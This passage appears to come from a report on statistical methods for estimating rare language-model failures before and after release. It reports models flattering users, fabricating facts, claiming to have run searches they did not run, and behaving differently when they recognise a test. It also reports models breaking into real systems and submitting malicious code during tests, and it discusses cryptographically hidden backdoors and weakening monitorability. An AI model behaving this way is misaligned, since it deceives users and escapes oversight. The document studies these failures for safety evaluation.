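For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 then reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces it by a third again, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, although no prompt in the test set did so more than about once in 10,000 tries.

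Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the measured values.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence.

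The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this figure and the 72 per cent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. A developer with only one forecast cannot tell whether it is one of these.

To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword, and the average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

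The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, and the later prompts came from the same generator as the earlier ones. Real users and attackers change what they ask, but Jones and colleagues did not study such changes.

### Importance sampling

Another approach is to make the rare failure common and then correct for having done so. Instead of sampling from the original distribution *p*, the tester samples from a proposal *q* that produces the failure more often, and gives each failure *x* the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate from *k* samples is

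(1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the samples that failed

Suppose a model gives one particular harmful reply once in a million attempts, and the proposal gives it once in ten. A thousand samples from the proposal contain about 100 harmful replies, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵. The estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. A thousand samples from the model itself would almost certainly contain no harmful replies.

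Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, provided the proposal can produce every failure that the model can, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose the same model also has a second harmful reply, which it gives once in 100,000 attempts but the proposal gives only once in a million. A run of a thousand samples will probably miss this reply, and the estimate will still be one in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million. About one run in a thousand will include the second reply, with a weight of 10, and give an estimate of about 1 per cent, which is far too high. The propensity bound has a similar weakness.

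### Four estimators on very small models

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, compared methods of estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice for the next one. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code. They found the true rates by brute force, running about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost never produce any of these tokens.

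Two of the methods use importance sampling:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* calculates how much each possible input token, in each position, would raise the target token's score. It then picks helpful tokens more often, position by position.
- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can find combinations of tokens that only work together.

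The other two never need to find an input that causes the output:

- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* records the model's final activations on *n* ordinary inputs and splits each one into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target token. It combines every first part with every second part, which turns *n* recorded activations into n² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.
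- *Gaussian Logit Difference* measures how far the target's score falls short of the winning score, fits a bell curve to the shortfall, and reads off the chance that it reaches zero.

Both types of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference, which was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The position-by-position method was more accurate on the smaller models, and the random walk was more accurate on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

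Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that avoid a search, because importance sampling fails whenever its search does. For example, a model might compute a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input and estimate the output's probability as zero, but treating the outputs as random would give a very accurate estimate. Some backdoors hide their triggers with similar cryptography, so an estimate that needs an example of the failure will miss them.

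In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs as Wu and Hilton and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with these zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the correct answers, which someone testing a real model doesn't have.

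The ranking also depended on how the researchers scored mistakes. Wu and Hilton used the formula

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

where *p* is the true rate and *q* the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 points and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to guess too high, so it does well under this rule. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, their own method came first on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. An auditor of catastrophic risks may prefer the method that guesses high, and someone who has to act on every warning may not.

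These experiments used inputs made of independent random tokens and counted a single output token as the failure. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since the failures that matter usually involve long replies or actions in the world.

### Harmful replies to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole replies. They first showed how misleading a single reply can be by giving five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round the models' safeguards, and comparing the most likely reply with 10,000 random ones.

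| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many replies, even rare false alarms by the judge matter. A judge that flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 per cent of requests even if every reply were harmless. The judge in this study was probably better. If its false alarms were spread evenly, the OLMo result means it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's replies. But no estimate of a model's failure rate can be reliable below the judge's error rate.

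To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues made the model less likely to refuse by adding a pattern to its activations. Adding the pattern strongly produces more harmful replies but makes them less like the original model's. They therefore let the altered model start the reply and the original finish it, or blended the two models' probabilities, and chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

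The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar accuracy. With 500 samples, it could estimate rates of about one in 10,000. The researchers checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinarily sampled replies per request and left out requests that produced no harmful replies in that sample. The comparison therefore doesn't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures.

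In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe version of the model, but they use it for extrapolation. At each step they blend the two models' scores for the next token:

blended score = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe version

One method estimates how often a model complies with a harmful request by blending it with a model that complies more often. It measures the blend's compliance rate at values of α, the original model's share of the blend, where compliance is fairly common, then extends the trend to α = 1, which is the original model alone. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If the blend complies 10 per cent of the time at α = 0.5 and 1 per cent at α = 0.6, the original should comply about once in a million attempts.

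Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and better than importance sampling. But they scored it by AUROC, which measures only ranking, so the predicted rates could all be ten times too low. They also observed the straight line in only one small model, and it may not continue where nobody can check.

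### RARETRAP

Some failures come in degrees, and the tester can approach them in stages. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each included in the one before, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

Each factor can be large enough to measure even if the product is tiny. Engineers have long used this to estimate the chance that a structure will collapse. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it in RARETRAP, a tool that needs only a model's replies. They studied replies that run on for far too long and replies that repeat themselves endlessly. For length, the tool works as follows:

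1. It generates 1,000 random prompts and records how long each reply is.
2. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest replies, and the shortest of these replies sets a threshold.
3. It makes small random changes to these prompts to get 900 more. If a change brings the reply below the threshold, the tool keeps the previous prompt instead.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length, then multiplies the shares together.

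For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and each stage kept a tenth of its prompts. In the last stage, 33.5 per cent reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The whole procedure used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such reply. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens for 1.3 per cent of prompts.

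RARETRAP found both failures in all ten open-weight models. In four cases, Eshra and colleagues also measured the rate by ordinary sampling, and the average of five RARETRAP runs was within the margin of error each time. They claim accuracy only within the range covered by these checks.

The method works because a long reply is a step towards a longer one. Many serious failures, such as attacking a website, have no such intermediate steps, so a tester who wants to approach them in stages first has to invent a measure of how close the model came to failing.

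### PosteriorBench

Importance sampling would be very accurate if its proposal produced only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. This ideal proposal is called the posterior. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how close existing methods come to it and how much computing they need.

They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is small enough to sample on a huge scale. For each of 20 prompts from real users, they generated 50 million short replies, one billion in all, and labelled each reply for seven behaviours that a simple text search can recognise, such as swearing, using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. From the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, they chose 21 tasks in which the behaviour occurred at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Even the rarest of these behaviours appeared in hundreds of replies, so they could compare each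 method's output with real examples.

They measured the difference in two directions. Writing p_S for the true distribution of failing replies and q_S for the method's, they calculated

- the average of log(p_S/q_S) over true examples, which is high if the method misses ways in which the model fails, and
- the average of log(q_S/p_S) over the method's examples, which is high if the method produces failures that the model itself would hardly ever produce.

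A perfect method scores zero on both. To pass, a method had to produce the behaviour in at least 10 per cent of its replies, and each reply could use at most twice the resources of one from the original model.

No method was both faithful and light on compute. Writing special instructions for the model, or adding a pattern to its activations, took little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training a copy of the model on true examples gave better results after about a million runs. Four families of more complex training methods from earlier research did no better overall than this simpler method.

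The table shows the scores on one task, in which the model swears when a user asks what "get sandbagged" means.

| Method | Runs of the model | Missed failures (first score) | Unrealistic failures (second score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on true examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Choosing the best of many instructions | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Adding a pattern to activations | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

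A score of 25 means that the method typically gives a true example about 1/e²⁵, or less than one ten-billionth, of the probability it should have. Training did far better. However, the model swears in about 1 in 18,000 replies to this question, so 3.7 million ordinary replies would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7 per cent without any training or access to the weights. The trained copy can produce further examples with little computation, but it hardly helps a tester who only wants to know how often the model swears.

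The results suggest that the efficiency gains Angell and colleagues report are less general than they seemed. Models have a well-known pattern of activations for refusing requests, which makes it relatively easy to build a proposal that complies. For other behaviours, Xun and colleagues found that adding a pattern often failed, and that failure depended more on which behaviour they targeted than on how rare it was. They did confirm that one of Angell and colleagues' techniques, letting the original model finish the reply, brought the estimates closer to the true value for every method they tried it on.

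The low-compute methods also scored badly on two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Xun and colleagues then tested two harder behaviours from WeirdChat, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, with a language model as the judge. Every method did worse on these than on the main tasks, although the small model showed each behaviour more than once in 5,000 replies.

### Whose inputs, and whose judgement

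Every rate in this section has the form

rate = sum over inputs x of D(x) × P(the oracle flags the reply to x)

where D(x) is the chance of drawing input *x*. Changing *D* or the oracle changes the answer, even if the model stays the same. In Gaikwad's experiment, the clean result on 75 English requests limits Llama 3.1 8B's rate on such requests to 4 per cent by the rule of three, yet the rate on translations was 9.3 per cent. The limit was valid, but only for English.

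Small changes in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 rewordings of each request that were not designed to defeat the safeguards. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. For the riskiest rewording, which asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently", it was 19 per cent. They also used some of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests, and predicting the risk for a new topic would be harder.

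RARETRAP builds its prompts as random strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a chosen language model. Eshra and colleagues tried vocabularies from different models, and the next table shows how often a reply reached 20,000 tokens.

| Model tested | Prompts built from its own vocabulary | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
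| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Only the right-hand column compares the models on the same prompts, and Mistral has the highest rate of the five in that column. Neither column measures how often the models would do this in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues describe the figures as controlled reference measures, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

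Developers can bring *D* closer to real use by drawing on past conversations, as in deployment simulation, but this doesn't cover what attackers or future users will ask. For a model that might behave well only while it believes it is in training, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive after release, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. "Catastrophic" would have to be defined strictly enough that a well-behaved model could never take such an action by accident. The estimator would also have to be accurate at probabilities far lower than anyone has been able to check.

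Even an accurate failure rate can be the wrong figure for a safety decision if someone chooses inputs to cause failures. A random input has a negligible chance of triggering a backdoor that requires a valid digital signature, but someone with the signing key can trigger it every time.

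## Comparing pre-release findings with behaviour after release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update had passed the company's checks, but within two days it was clear that the model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

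After release, testers can compare the failures that users encounter with the ones they predicted, and they no longer have to guess which inputs the model will receive. The comparison is incomplete because it includes only failures that users report or the developer's monitoring detects. An attacker who finds a vulnerability may not report it, and a very rare failure may not occur for months.

### The GPT-4o update

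OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
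| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, also discourages sycophancy. The company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that work into a test that a model had to pass before release.

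The trial with users had an oracle problem because it judged the model by users' approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning. A larger trial would have measured that approval more precisely but would still have been misleading. Approval may also have helped cause the sycophancy, since the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

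Only the hands-on testers noticed anything wrong. OpenAI launched the update despite their doubts because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The episode is a good reason to take such doubts seriously, but "slightly off" doesn't identify what is wrong, and one case can't show how often testers have the same feeling about an update that turns out to be fine.

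OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing problems with deception, reliability or personality to block a launch, even without a precise measurement. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. The new tests should help catch another sycophantic model, but the volunteers and hands-on testers are more likely to catch a behaviour that nobody has written a test for.

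### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to preview a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that people had with an older model and let the new model continue them:

1. They pick user messages at random from the older model's recent conversations, remove identifying details, and delete everything after each chosen message.
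2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds, then freeze the list and the instructions for the judging model. The share of replies that the judge flags for each behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge examines the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

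Freezing the categories prevents anyone from redefining a behaviour after release to make a forecast look better. Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the forecast then predicts only the judge's verdicts. If the judge misses the same kind of failure both times, the two rates can agree even though both are too low.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

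The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April with forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, although the final versions were made after release.

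### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions for harmful content with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

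A developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times, a much smaller lead than on the large changes alone. Only 4 of the 13 large changes involved the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, though the simulation got all four right. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses on large changes were for extremist content. In that category, the prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models, so they gave no direction.

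Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
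|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This behaviour was forecast to become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

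The researchers had also predicted that the simulation would beat a very simple rule, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. It did not. They scored a forecast *p* by

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

where *K* is the number of replies flagged among *N* real ones. The score is lower when the forecast makes the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the simple rule on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, and the statistical test gave no support for the prediction (p = 0.66).

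That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Excluding only fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead of the simple rule. An early version of the analysis favoured the simulation because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple rule look worse. Even with that error, the difference was not statistically significant.

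The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. It came closer than the simple rule of predicting no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simple rule is hard to beat on those. The simulation did worse on average, but it can still be useful because the simple rule can't provide any warning of a dangerous new model.

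To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which would reproduce the real rates if the simulation were perfect. For the behaviours with the largest errors, most of the gap came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and relatively little came from changes in what users asked. Without the differences between environments, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, a difference in how it generated the replies, but whether this solves the problem will have to be tested on another release.

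### Whether the audit found anything new

Step 3 is the most relevant to unknown kinds of failure. Calculator hacking is the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations from the releases they studied. It appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI did not find it in advance with this method. The researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have caught it. They describe this as limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

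A preregistered hypothesis for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in real ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. An audit of 700,000 conversations after release found no new kind, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold comes from a calculation like the rule of three. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286 per cent would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it would appear fewer than ten times is about 0.5 per cent. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times, and so might be missed, is at most 5 per cent.

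The weak point is the assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times. If it caught only those that appeared at least 100 times, the threshold would rise to about 0.018 per cent. Even if the assumption holds, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could produce a new misbehaviour more than 2,800 times a day without contradicting the hypothesis.

OpenAI also does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the resulting bias. They also stress the need for other methods aimed at rare failures.

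The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react or how a problem might build up over several turns. In early experiments, however, simulating more turns brought no meaningful gain.

### Agents and outside auditors

An agent's behaviour depends on files, websites and other services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

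They then showed a judging model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had no extra help and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all four aids, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test used work by OpenAI's own employees, and only cases where the researchers had the complete code, so other agents may be harder to simulate.

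Outside auditors don't have access to a developer's private conversations, so the researchers tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were right about which of two models would show less of a behaviour 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to spot large differences between models, but not to check a developer's forecasts closely.

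### Unnamed failures in real conversations

Once a model is in use, developers can also look for failures they haven't specified in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user became more upset, frustrated or discouraged, and to judge whether something the assistant did was responsible. It then groups similar cases to reveal patterns.

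In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows. The failure became obvious only when the user's next message complained that all the data had gone. A simulation that stops after one reply would not include that message. In another case, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue instead of doing the work. No single reply was a serious fault, so a judge scoring each one separately could easily have passed them all.

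Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. A worsening mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to read, but most violations may still be in the others. For example, if the mood worsened in 10 per cent of conversations, and 4 per cent of these contained a violation compared with 2 per cent of the rest, the conversations with a worsening mood would contain only 18 per cent of all violations.

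User unhappiness is also the weakest signal for failures that please people. Many users who received flattery from GPT-4o in April 2025 liked it, so their mood did not reveal the problem. The judges sometimes found faults that users had apparently not noticed, but the search still began with conversations in which the user seemed unhappy.

Sheahan checked the judges in two ways. Without being told what to look for, they picked up known differences between models, such as GPT-5's less warm tone compared with GPT-4o. They also took a test made of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, with severity ratings from human experts. The test scored them by

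F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the judge's alarms that are real. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, two earlier OpenAI models. The recall in this formula leaves out any problem that the experts didn't recognise. The test set also contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so a larger share of alarms would be false in real use.

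Both of OpenAI's studies include only people whose settings allow the company to use their conversations to improve its models. The main simulation also excludes:

- Temporary Chats
- OpenAI employees
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API)
- the coding agent Codex
- conversations with attached files.

The published rates describe a large part of ChatGPT's use, but the worst failures may occur outside it. People may be more likely to opt out or use a temporary chat when the subject is sensitive. Many companies also build their own agents through the API, and agents can do more damage than a chat reply can.

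### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort any pre-release evidence. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

The size of the error depends on two things, as a simple formula shows. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of test runs, fails at a rate *g* in those runs and fails at a rate *f* otherwise, then

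measured failure rate = a·g + (1 − a)·f

Suppose *a*, the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, is 96 per cent. Suppose also that the model fails 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. The measured failure rate would be 0.2 per cent. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there would be 5 per cent, which is 25 times the measured rate. If suspecting a test doesn't change how the model behaves, the measured rate is correct whatever the value of *a*.

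Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure how often GPT-5.2 recognised tests or could have recognised them. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also counted "metagaming", any reasoning about how people or software oversee the model.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
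|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

By these measures, the simulation is far closer to real use than ordinary tests are. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. Before a real release, the new model would continue an older model's conversations, and a capable model might detect the change of style. The first measure also shows only that a model asked to look for signs of a test can recognise one, not that the model taking the test did.

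Newer models notice more often that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. In one test covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

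This matters for deployment simulation too, because OpenAI's judges read the model's reasoning to detect dishonesty. For example, they count a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If later models' reasoning no longer showed this, the measured rate would fall even if the models fabricated facts just as often.

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic has published a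 figure related to *a* in the formula, but not the difference between *f* and *g*, which is needed to correct the measured failure rate.

The direction of the effect is not obvious, because a model that believes its situation is simulated may also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

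AISI had its own incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. This suggests that a mistaken belief about the target was not the main cause. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test, so the lower rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both.

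### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

The four break-ins also show that a search can miss failures even when testers know what they are looking for. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which Anthropic had overlooked until staff were collecting material for the evaluation group METR.

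Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the scan misses few such incidents, since a scan that caught only half of them would find all four only one time in 16. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the scan, and they all came from tests built by the same partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

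Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the full argument, which treats two kinds of undiscovered misalignment separately. Anthropic thinks severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and how it trained and tested the current models. It argues that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some situation-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

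In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

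That last doubt is the most serious. By the same reasoning as for AuditBench, if Anthropic's methods would give a result of "low" 90 per cent of the time even when the risk was high, that result would at best reduce a 10 per cent chance of high risk to about 9 per cent. METR's reason for agreeing may also stop holding, because it depends on limits to what the models can do, and each new model may be more capable.

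The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the argument without searching the models themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
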